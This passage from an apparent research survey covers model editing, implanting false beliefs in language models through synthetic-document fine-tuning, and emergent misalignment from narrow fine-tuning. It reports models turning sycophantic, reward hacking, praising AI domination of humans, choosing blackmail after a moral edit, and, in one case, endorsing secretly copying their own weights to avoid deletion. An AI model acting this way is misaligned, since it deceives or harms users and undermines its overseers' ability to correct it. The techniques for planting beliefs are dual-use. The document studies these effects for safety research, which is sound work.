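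Liu and colleagues also ran a test without negation, asking the edited model whether statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" are true or false. The right answer is then "true" rather than the edited word. On CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B edited with MEMIT completed 93.4% of the original prompts correctly but called only 37.3% of the new facts true. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6% with MEMIT, and 95.6% and 76.5% with AlphaEdit. The researchers left out statements that the model had accepted both before and after the edit, so a general habit of answering "true" doesn't explain the Llama results. Many of the edits to Llama did more than associate a name with a word.

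### Newer models can reason from an edit

More recent evidence also suggests that an edit can be useful even if it creates little more than an association. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the older editing methods to newer models, then questioned them as an ordinary chatbot user would. Each question took two steps to answer. For example, after an edit changed who someone's father was, the model had to name the position the father held. Another model marked each answer from 0 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the marks to 0 to 100.

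Editing with ROME raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 6.4 to 65.8. The answers after the edit tended to be entirely right or entirely wrong, with 56.7% receiving full marks and 24.2% none. More capable models also did better. With MEMIT, scores rose from 47 for the weakest of the four models to about 61 for the strongest.

In 81.3% of the correct answers, the edited model first wrote down the new fact and then reasoned from it. This may reconcile the result with the negation test, because an association between a name and a word is enough to make the model write the new fact, and it can then reason from that text much as it does when the fact is in the prompt.

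The association still causes errors elsewhere. When Ye and colleagues had the same edited model complete statements about a different property of the subject, it gave the edited answer a higher probability than the correct one in 67% of cases, compared with 6% for the unedited model. An edited model can therefore score well on consequences and still show a lot of spillover.

### Measuring how deeply a model believes something

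Slocum and colleagues divide belief depth, introduced earlier, into three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that are only indirectly related to it.
- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble those for statements it takes to be true.

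Researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. They grouped the facts into four classes by how plausible the model was likely to find them.

| Class | Why it is easy or hard to implant | Example |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Nothing in the training data contradicts it | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the training data ends | It contradicts some of the data but not basic knowledge | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
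| Subtle | It sounds plausible but is technically wrong | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | It contradicts basic science or history | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared prompting, direct weight editing and synthetic document fine-tuning, and tried to get the best out of each. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact and kept the one that worked best. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit and broke each description of the false world into single-sentence edits.

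One implanted fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied this fact broadly, the researchers asked it for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot their ovens run. Models edited by prompting or with synthetic documents usually applied the false fact in these tasks. AlphaEdit performed poorly, often implanting one aspect or consequence of the fact without producing a coherent belief.

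When the researchers challenged the models, those that had the false fact only in their prompt often gave it up, while those trained on synthetic documents mostly kept it. In one test, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Some of the models trained on documents tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from those documents. Letting another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens barely changed its belief in the implanted facts. In one case it noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F.

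A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, so it can test how the model represents a fact internally. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. Most of the exceptions were implanted facts that were egregiously false. A stricter test searched for any single direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. It found one that worked for most of the facts, but not for any of those set after the training data ended or for three of the five set before. Even where this probe succeeds, the model may not disbelieve the fact. The synthetic documents contain more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of that wording.

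Training on synthetic documents failed most often with egregiously false facts. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. So a model can seem to believe or reject the same fact, depending on how the question comes up. The best predictor of success was the probability the unedited model assigned to the false answer, which explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most measures.

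The comparison with AlphaEdit is imperfect because AlphaEdit is designed to change short statements about a subject and received a list of sentences, while the other method had 40,000 documents. But the amount of text doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied only how many kinds there were, more variety had little effect on answers to direct questions but greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirect reasoning. Paraphrases of a single description did worst on those tests. Whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none made no difference.

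The size of the change to the weights doesn't explain the difference either. Slocum and colleagues restricted the fine-tuning to rank-one changes, the mathematically simplest kind, which ROME also makes to its single matrix. After ten passes through the documents instead of one, the model again held the false facts firmly. What a model learns from an edit seems to depend more on how many different situations the training text covers than on how much of the model changes.

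### Making a model believe its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each fact or set of facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to use a single run instead. The researchers generated documents about many false facts and put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, so that the model learned to write as though the tagged fact were true. They then put new facts in the tag.

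They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact and never named the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about new facts, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. Most of the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably makes the result look better than it is. On facts from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after training on 4,000.

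On questions about causes and on rough estimates, the model trained on many tagged facts came close to one trained on documents about a single fact, except for events after its training data ended. It backed down more easily when a user challenged it. But training on a single false fact weakened a model's ability to tell real things from fictional ones, a side effect unrelated to the fact itself, while the model trained on many tagged facts kept most of this ability.

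A model can act on a fact without believing it. After training, Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, acted on about 90% of the tagged facts, but in at most 20% of cases it did so without citing the prompt. It mostly treated the tag as an instruction to follow.

The researchers tried to remove this habit from the smaller models with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that used the fact and didn't mention the tag. The measured belief rate rose, but the reward was almost the same as the measure, so the models may just have learned not to mention where the fact came from. To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a tool that translates activations in the middle layers into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These came up often when the original model read a false fact in the tag, but in the trained models they were about as rare as for true facts. This is some evidence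 against hidden disbelief, although the count would miss any disbelief that doesn't show up as one of those words.

### How far should a fact spread?

All these tests depend on someone knowing which other answers should change. Hase and colleagues argue that often nobody does. Philosophers who study belief revision, or how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, have worked on the same problem. The classical theory, from 1985, requires the agent to keep its beliefs consistent and to give up those that explain least, but there is no agreed way to decide which beliefs those are.

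The earlier example involved learning that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. For such cases, the philosopher David Lewis proposed considering the possible world most similar to the actual one. But making Obama Canadian puts his presidency in doubt, and making Trudeau American does the same for his time as prime minister. It isn't obvious which change is smaller.

W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described a person's beliefs as a web. Beliefs near the edge can change with little effect on the rest. Central beliefs can be given up too, but they support many others, so much of the web must then be revised. Hase and colleagues give the example of editing a model to believe that the moon is made of cheese, which leaves open whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Edits to central beliefs have the most consequences, and those consequences are the hardest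 to list, so tests are weakest for the edits that most need them. Slocum and colleagues' results fit Quine and Ullian's description, since egregious facts, which conflict with the most other knowledge, were the hardest to implant.

The right response also depends on what the model believed before, since two rational agents with different prior beliefs can draw different conclusions from the same evidence. An answer that looks like a missed consequence may therefore be a reasonable inference from the model's other beliefs. Many consequences are also matters of degree. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change our estimate of how likely it is to be venomous, but few people could say by how much.

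Ye and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of language models. An edit specifies the answer to one prompt or a few, and infinitely many possible models give that answer but differ on everything else. How the edited model answers other questions therefore depends on the starting model and the details of the method, including details nobody chose for that purpose. For example, most locate-then-edit methods inherit their learning rate from ROME. This setting controls how large a step the optimiser takes when it searches for the new value. Ye and colleagues lowered it from 0.5 to 0.01, which reduced MEMIT's tendency to give the new answer to the wrong questions. The change worked better than a published extension of MEMIT built to solve that problem.

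Synthetic documents offer a practical way around this, because the developer can specify what else is true in a world where the edited fact holds. For example, if gravity follows an inverse cube law, either the length of the year changes or something keeps it the same. Slocum and colleagues settle such questions in the description they use to generate the documents. The developer chooses the fact's consequences and teaches them to the model, without determining which consequences are correct.

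A correct answer exists if researchers build the world themselves. Hase and colleagues took 100,000 facts from Wikidata and added rules linking some properties to others so that, for example, where people studied affected their likely occupation. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences generated from this world. They gave the same sentences to an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which assigns each belief a probability and updates it by the laws of probability.

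One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. The Bayesian reasoner's best guess at her occupation then changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the language model's did not. Across all the edits that should have changed a linked fact, the model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time and the linked fact correctly 1% of the time. By the usual standards these edits were excellent, because they worked and hardly changed the model's answers about other people.

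The model was tiny, and it hadn't learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean, so larger models may do better. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that they do, at least when they can reason in steps. Even in this artificial world, the right answer depended on the researchers' choices about which properties depend on which and how much evidence an edit should count as. In one version an edit counted as 1,000 observations, and in another as just enough to make the new fact 95% probable.

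### When the edited item is a value

Hase and colleagues include moral values and goals among the things model editing might eventually control. None of the experiments above tested this, and Slocum and colleagues say their results don't cover normative beliefs. But deciding how far a change should spread is likely to be even harder for a value than for a fact.

Questions about values often have no right answer for a tester to check against. If a developer edits a model to care more about candour, how far the change should reach depends on how much the model also cares about kindness and privacy, which the edit doesn't specify. The Bayesian standard doesn't help, because it covers how probabilities should respond to evidence but not how preferences should change. The developer has to decide how far the new value should reach and describe it in enough situations for the model to learn it.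 Companies do roughly this when they train models on documents about values.

A value like honesty is also closer to the centre of the web than Darrieux's mother tongue is. If values behave like facts, a value that conflicts with much of a model's earlier training may hold in some contexts and fail in others, as the inverse cube law did. The earlier finding that edits to expert judgment often worked poorly when the expert's view was far from the model's own is consistent with this. But nobody has run a comparison like Slocum and colleagues' on values.

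Testers could also use these tests on changes to a model's values. A model that describes itself as candid may have learned only to connect its name with the word "candid", just as an edited model connects Darrieux with English. A tester could ask it to play an adviser who is not candid and see whether its behaviour changes. The tester could also give it a task in which candour matters but nobody mentions it, such as reporting on code that doesn't work, and then argue for several turns that a small omission would do no harm.

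Hase and colleagues also raise the possibility that a language model has no single set of beliefs and instead reproduces those of whichever author or character fits the text. An edit might then change only one of these characters. If the edit targeted a fact, the model would give inconsistent answers about it. If it targeted a value such as honesty, the model might be candid as a chat assistant but deceptive when a task puts it in another role.

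## What else changes when a behaviour or value is trained in?

Developers usually change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on examples, which cover only a few kinds of situation. In other situations, the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises from those examples. Sometimes training on one task changes how the model behaves on unrelated tasks.

### The insecure code experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe the best-known case, which they first reported in 2025, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. None of the requests mentioned security. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new programming tasks, as intended, but it also gave harmful answers to ordinary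 questions. Some of these answers asserted that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or recommended breaking the law.

The researchers measured the change by asking both models eight open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm and for coherence, and the researchers excluded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The eight questions were a selected set, however, and the 2025 version of the work reports a rate of about 6% on 48 other questions that the researchers had registered in advance.

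Two controls help show what caused this. Models trained in much the same way on secure code didn't become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code in examples where the user had asked for it, such as to teach a class about security, so the code's flaws can't be the whole explanation either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent implied by the answers matters. Slipping a flaw into a stranger's program implies a different sort of character than writing a flawed program for a lesson. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports a related explanation, that fine-tuning strengthens a harmful character the model could already represent.

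Emergent misalignment is also different from the loss of a model's safety training. When the researchers fine-tuned other models to comply with harmful requests, those models complied but didn't become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests, but gave harmful answers to innocent ones.

The training data needn't contain anything a reader would recognise as harmful. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then deleted the instruction and trained GPT-4o on the 14,927 sequences, in which numbers such as 666 and 911 were common. The trained model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the test questions had the same format as the training examples. Training on numbers from a model with no such instruction had almost no effect.

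Answer format also mattered for the models trained on insecure code. When the researchers asked for answers written as Python strings, misalignment rose in all of these models, including some that had seemed unaffected. A tester who asks only plain questions can therefore miss this conditional misalignment.

### Other data and other models

Researchers later found the effect in many other settings. Betley and colleagues report that it was almost absent in weaker OpenAI models but reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, the newest they tested. They also found it in a base model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained as an assistant, so assistant training isn't necessary for the effect. Other groups produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with misalignment rates of up to 40%.

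In all these cases someone wrote or generated bad examples on purpose, but reward hacking can produce similar behaviour without them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Reward hacking means getting the score through a loophole, for instance by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that experimental models became broadly misaligned after learning to reward hack in training environments taken from real production use. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the effect in a simple open-source environment, with four or five training runs per setting. A flaw in the scoring could therefore cause misalignment during ordinary development, without anyone intending it.

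Even fine-tuning on harmless data has some effect. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned one model on aesthetic preferences and another on scatological ones. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, 5.9% of the first model's coherent answers and 4.5% of the second's counted as misaligned. These rates are a useful baseline for judging models trained on malicious data. A rate of 20% or 50% is well above the baseline, but a rate of 5% may not be due to the malicious content.

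### Training in a value

Most of these experiments trained in something bad. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen values, including thirteen that a developer might want: empathy, creativity, honesty, curiosity, fairness, personalization, legality, engagement, privacy, open-mindedness, humour, justice and discretion. The other two, deception and violence, were included for comparison.

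The researchers started from four public datasets that pair each question with a better and a worse answer. They used a language model to list the values each answer expressed. To train in honesty, for example, they kept only the pairs in which just one answer expressed honesty and treated that answer as the better one, even if the original rating had favoured the other. They then trained eight open models with direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to produce the preferred answers and less likely to produce the rejected ones. The models had 8 to 13 billion parameters and included both base models and models already trained as assistants.

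The researchers had the models write on 212 political topics and labelled the values expressed in the texts. Training alone had little effect on the assistants. On average, a trained value appeared in 4.5% of the texts from Mistral's assistant, compared with 2.8% before training. With a system prompt asking for the value, the figure was 43% without training and 49% with it. The side effects below come from models that were both trained and prompted, so training may not have caused all of them.

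The table gives six of the fifteen values. The middle column covers models with assistant training, and the last covers all eight models.

| Value trained in | Values expressed most often afterwards | Refusals of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Empathy, understanding, inclusivity, respect, compassion | Rose |
| Honesty | Honesty, respect, transparency, fairness, accuracy | Rose |
| Privacy | Privacy, respect, transparency, accountability, understanding | Rose |
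| Creativity | Creativity, innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding | Fell the most |
| Deception | Transparency, accountability, understanding, respect, justice | Fell |
| Violence | Respect, understanding, inclusivity, justice, empathy | Fell |

Related values tended to appear together, perhaps partly because their labels overlap in meaning. A model that labels a text with "creativity" will often add "innovation" too. Understanding and respect each appear in five of the six rows, and these assistants seem to express them habitually.

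The results for deception and violence are more worrying. These models mostly wrote about politics in terms of transparency and respect, as if the training had failed. But they refused harmful instructions from AdvBench, a set of 500, less often than before the training. A developer who checked only which values the models expressed would have missed this.

Training a model to express creativity reduced refusals more than training in deception or violence did, although there is no obvious reason why creativity would make a model less safe. The training pairs may have contributed. In about half of the creativity pairs, the answer that expressed creativity had originally been rated worse, so the researchers reversed the preference. If raters had marked that answer down because it was harmful, the reversal rewarded a harmful answer. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

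Arora and colleagues tested the models for fourteen humanlike behaviours, such as claiming to have feelings or a body. Training in any of the fifteen values made the models use more empathetic and validating language. Mistral's assistant expressed the most empathy and emotion after training for open-mindedness, and it claimed a physical form after training for humour. The researchers describe the models as more sycophantic, but the test measured how much the models validated the user, and validating someone's feelings isn't the same as agreeing with a false claim.

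It is also uncertain how much of the increase the particular values caused. The researchers compared each model with its unmodified version, so some of the increase may come from preference training in general, or from having any value in the prompt. Empathy is also the most common of the fifteen values in the four datasets, and it is hard to label. When people checked the examples meant to show empathy, they found it in only 38% of them, compared with 84% for honesty.

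### Warmth and false agreement

A validating tone would matter less if the answers stayed accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to sound warmer makes its answers less accurate. They had chatbot replies from real conversations with people rewritten to sound warmer while keeping their content. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, on the warmer replies.

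The warm models' error rate rose on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase, after adjusting for differences between tasks and models, was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

The gap grew when the researchers added a personal remark to the question. If the user said they were sad, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals. If the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. With both, it was 12.1. Agreeing with a wrong suggestion is sycophancy in the stricter sense, because the model endorses something false that the user believes.

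The researchers also tried to rule out other causes. Warm replies were shorter, but an average gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. When they fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, the change in errors ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13, depending on the model and task. So fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself cause the loss of accuracy, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth. Asking for warmth in the system prompt also lowered accuracy, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

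Standard tests missed almost all of this. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the MMLU knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. The training seems to have left the models' knowledge largely intact but changed how often they put it ahead of pleasing the user.

### When a new fact changes behaviour

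Editing a fact can also unintentionally change how a model behaves. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a search for such changes after edits with ROME, the locate-then-edit method covered earlier. One of the target facts was that Tirana is the capital of Albania. On unrelated prompts, the edited model tended to drift into the politics of Albania and the Soviet Union, and it often described entertainers as political figures. It was also more willing to justify deception or harm. A standard personality test that compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" showed almost no change.

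In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) found that this kind of harm depends on how wrong the false facts are. They collected wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted them into five levels from slightly wrong to absurd, and trained Qwen3.6-27B on one level at a time. The model gave misaligned answers to about 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematics errors, and to over 60% after training on the worst. Models trained on correct answers stayed close to the original rate, and general ability hardly changed.

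The proposed explanation is that the model learns to assert things it still represents as false. After training, it wrote wrong answers, but when choosing between a right and a wrong answer, it still assigned more probability to the right one.

They then tested single facts, which is closer to how developers update a model. They chose twelve recent events whose true outcomes the model strongly preferred and trained in a false outcome for each. To see how much of the original belief survived, they used a linear probe, the kind of classifier that earlier experiments used to measure belief depth:

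surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / spread of scores on unrelated statements

A high value means the model still represents the true fact as more likely, even though it now gives the false one in its answers. Across the facts, surviving belief correlated with the rate of misaligned answers at 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on a second set. The main exception was a fact about Pluto, which caused more misalignment than its surviving belief predicted.

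The effects also depended on how the researchers presented a false fact. For one version of the training data, they told a model to assert the false outcome and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the outcome had happened, and its consequences. They deleted both sets of instructions before training. The second version, which told a coherent story, replaced the old belief more fully and caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

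This gives developers another reason to care about belief depth. A shallow edit may not carry over to a fact's consequences, as described earlier, and may also make the model less honest or more harmful on other subjects. But the evidence doesn't yet prove that the survival of the original belief is the cause. The more harmful version was trained on answers from a model instructed to mislead, and those answers may carry traces of that, as the number sequences from the "evil" model did. The correlation also holds among facts taught in the same way, which suggests that such traces aren't the whole explanation, but it is based on only a dozen facts.

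Checking the data before training would not have helped much. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, although it and a second filter flagged 76% to 99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. The researchers also measured how strongly the data activated traits such as dishonesty inside the model. This distinguished false facts from true ones, but didn't show which version of a false fact would do more damage.

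Training a model to believe a claim can also change behaviour that follows from the claim. In another 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 6,903 generated documents about an invented 2027 report that concluded that the most advanced language models were moral persons. The model accepted this conclusion on most tests of belief depth. The researcher then asked it 50 questions about an AI that had taken money from its user as payment for degrading work. The model sided with the AI in 38% of its answers, compared with almost none before fine-tuning.

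In longer conversations, the effect depended heavily on the subject. When an auditing model asked about AI welfare, the fine-tuned model called itself a moral person, although the invented report covered only other models. In one conversation it endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios, such as one where it had to delete another AI system, it acted much as it had before fine-tuning. There were at most five conversations per scenario, so the details may not be reliable. Overall, though, the same edit produced spillover in one setting and arguably failed to produce changes that should have followed in others.

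### Editing a moral judgement

Locate-then-edit methods can target moral behaviour directly. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, treat a situation as the subject of an edit and the model's response as the fact to change. In one example, a model playing a security guard who sees someone shoplifting answers that it would contact the authorities before the edit, and that it would blackmail the shoplifter after it. Other edits change whether the model judges an action to be wrong.

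Researchers tried to change models' answers to about 1,000 moral scenarios using prompts, a restricted form of fine-tuning, and ROME. The last two methods, which change a model's weights, usually produced the intended answer, whether the edit was meant to make the model better or worse. Prompts were less reliable. The researchers couldn't change the weights of commercial models, so they used only prompts on those. Newer commercial models were better at resisting prompts that pushed them towards harm.

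The researchers define a successful edit as one that leaves the model's answers to everything outside the edited scenarios unchanged. Many of the edits failed by this definition, because a single edit often changed the model's moral accuracy (how often it gave the accepted answer) across whole sets of other scenarios. Judgements about justice and virtue changed most, and those about duties least. The extended version, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), reports that scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a harmful edit of this kind would be hard to notice.

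A lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model has adopted worse values. In earlier experiments, an edited word sometimes turned up in answers where it didn't belong. If an edit changes one judgement from "wrong" to "acceptable", the model may simply say "acceptable" more often. That would lower its accuracy on other scenarios without changing how it weighs right and wrong. The effect on users could be just as bad, but a developer would need a different remedy.

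### How much of this depends on the test?

Most research on emergent misalignment uses Betley and colleagues' method, in which a judge model marks answers to a few questions and the researchers report a single rate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is broad but uneven, so the rate depends on which questions a tester asks. Gupta and colleagues found that it also depends on the judge and on the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. A model may also give bad advice because it has become less capable.

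In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: deception, sycophancy, hallucination, discrimination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers leave out items on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice isn't generalising when it gives more of it. Two judge models mark the answers, and separate tests measure capability.

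For each behaviour they compare how often it occurs before and after fine-tuning:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The formula divides by the largest possible increase, so the increase that a given shift represents depends on the starting rate. For example, if a model is deceptive in 60% of its answers before training, a shift of 0.425 means the rate rose to 77%.

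Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that earlier studies had used to cause misalignment. The table shows averages over the datasets.

| Model | Average shift | Deception | Sycophancy | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | −6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | +1.0 |
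| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | +1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | +0.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models showed almost no shift, so neither the subject of the training nor the test questions can explain the results. Loss of capability may explain part of Ministral's high score, but several other models became misaligned with little change in capability.

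The old method, which used Betley and colleagues' eight questions, measured how much a model had changed reasonably well. Its rates had a correlation of 0.84 with the average shift across all the fine-tuned models. It was much worse at identifying which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code or on one set of wrong mathematics answers averaged zero on the eight questions, even though insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18 and the wrong answers increased deception by 0.31.

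The zero for insecure code on the original questions is notable because this dataset started the field. It fits Betley and colleagues' finding that the effect is weak in less capable models. But it means that the 20% figure describes GPT-4o and shouldn't be applied to language models in general.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) raises a different doubt, which is that emergent misalignment may look easy to reverse only because of answer lengths in the training data. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on bad and good financial advice. The bad advice made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to cure it, and a second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again after the cure.

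Answer length therefore explains the apparent cure, but not why the model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues say that the effect is real but may be less robust than earlier work suggests. They did not find the sudden internal change that an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment. Their results come from one model and mostly from one kind of data, but they show that a feature as superficial as answer length can mislead researchers about how lasting a change is.

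These criticisms don't overturn the basic claim that training on a narrow set of bad examples can cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. Domingues and colleagues found this effect in most of the models they tested, using matched controls, and Rao and colleagues reproduced it while arguing for caution. Claims based on a harmful-behaviour rate of a few percent are much weaker, because training on harmless data can produce the same rate.

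It is also unclear whether more capable models are more susceptible. They were among the OpenAI models that Betley and colleagues compared, but EMERGE found no clear relationship between susceptibility and size, and the two newest models in the table changed least. This doesn't show that newer models are safe, because Gemma 4's deception score rose about as much as those of much more susceptible models, even though its average is low. Qwen3.8 may have changed little because the fine-tuning adjusted the attention part of only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs.

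No comparable benchmark exists for the side effects of training in good values, so claims about them depend on each study's own controls. The evidence on warmth is the strongest, because models trained on the same conversations in a cold style didn't lose accuracy in the same way. Arora and colleagues' finding about validating language held across fifteen values and eight models, but it needs a similar control, such as models trained on preference pairs chosen at random. Huang and colleagues could test their result by making morally neutral edits of the same size and checking whether moral accuracy still changes.

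## Why does narrow training change unrelated behaviour?

Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can also make it recommend crimes in response to ordinary questions. Researchers have proposed several explanations, but Domingues and colleagues say the matter is still contested.

The loss of safety training can't be the whole reason that narrow fine-tuning makes models misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect answers made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, reached a similar conclusion from the internals of Qwen2.5-32B. Fine-tuning on insecure code moved the model's activations back towards those of the version without assistant training, but fine-tuning on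 secure code moved them about as far and caused almost no misalignment.

### Four explanations and their predictions

| Explanation | How a narrow lesson becomes broad | What should follow if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Author inference | The examples are evidence about what kind of author writes them, and the model uses its representation of the author everywhere | The representation exists before fine-tuning, and the same examples do less harm when they have an innocent purpose |
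| Shared weights | Training changes weights that help with the narrow task, and other behaviour depends on the same weights | The effect is strongest on prompts that the model represents much as it represents the training prompts |
| Easier solution | Harmful behaviour everywhere takes a simpler change than harmful behaviour in one setting only | Training arrives at the broad solution unless the method leaves room for a narrow one |
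| Persona-model collapse | Training damages the model's ability to keep characters apart | Answers become cruder and less consistent in every role, not only that of the assistant |

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is easier than a narrow one. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of that work, the broad solution did better on measures of efficiency and stability. Drake and Eberstadt say it has lower loss, meaning it fits the training examples better.

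More than one of these explanations may be right. For example, if a model can already represent a harmful character, strengthening that character may be the easiest way to fit the training examples.

### Finding a persona before fine-tuning

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf looked for a representation of a text's writer in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first answered a question under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the writer as cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in the activations came from the description.

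Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of descriptions in each of four fields: medicine, finance, sport and code. The model's activations at each layer are a list of 5,120 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 5,120-dimensional space. For each field, Nadaf kept the four directions in this space that best captured the differences. These directions define the field's persona subspace.

The persona subspaces of different fields had an average overlap of 0.51, on a scale where 1 means identical. Two random subspaces of the same size would score about 0.0008. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal or casual, overlapped even more (0.80), so high overlap is not unique to personas. But only about 18% of what the persona subspaces shared lay within what the style subspaces shared, so the persona is mostly distinct from style. The descriptions of the writer all used the same sentence frame,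 which may account for some of the overlap.

### Removing and adding the persona

Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations at three middle layers. If the columns of a matrix Q are the persona directions at a layer and h is the activations there, the model continues with

h′ = h − QQᵀh

For example, if h is (3, 4) and the only persona direction is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4). The component along the persona direction is removed, and the rest is unchanged. Nadaf removed these components only during training, so the finished model's activations could include them again during testing.

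| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same intervention with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona from activations during fine-tuning | 0.0%, compared with 27.7% without removal | 27.5% |
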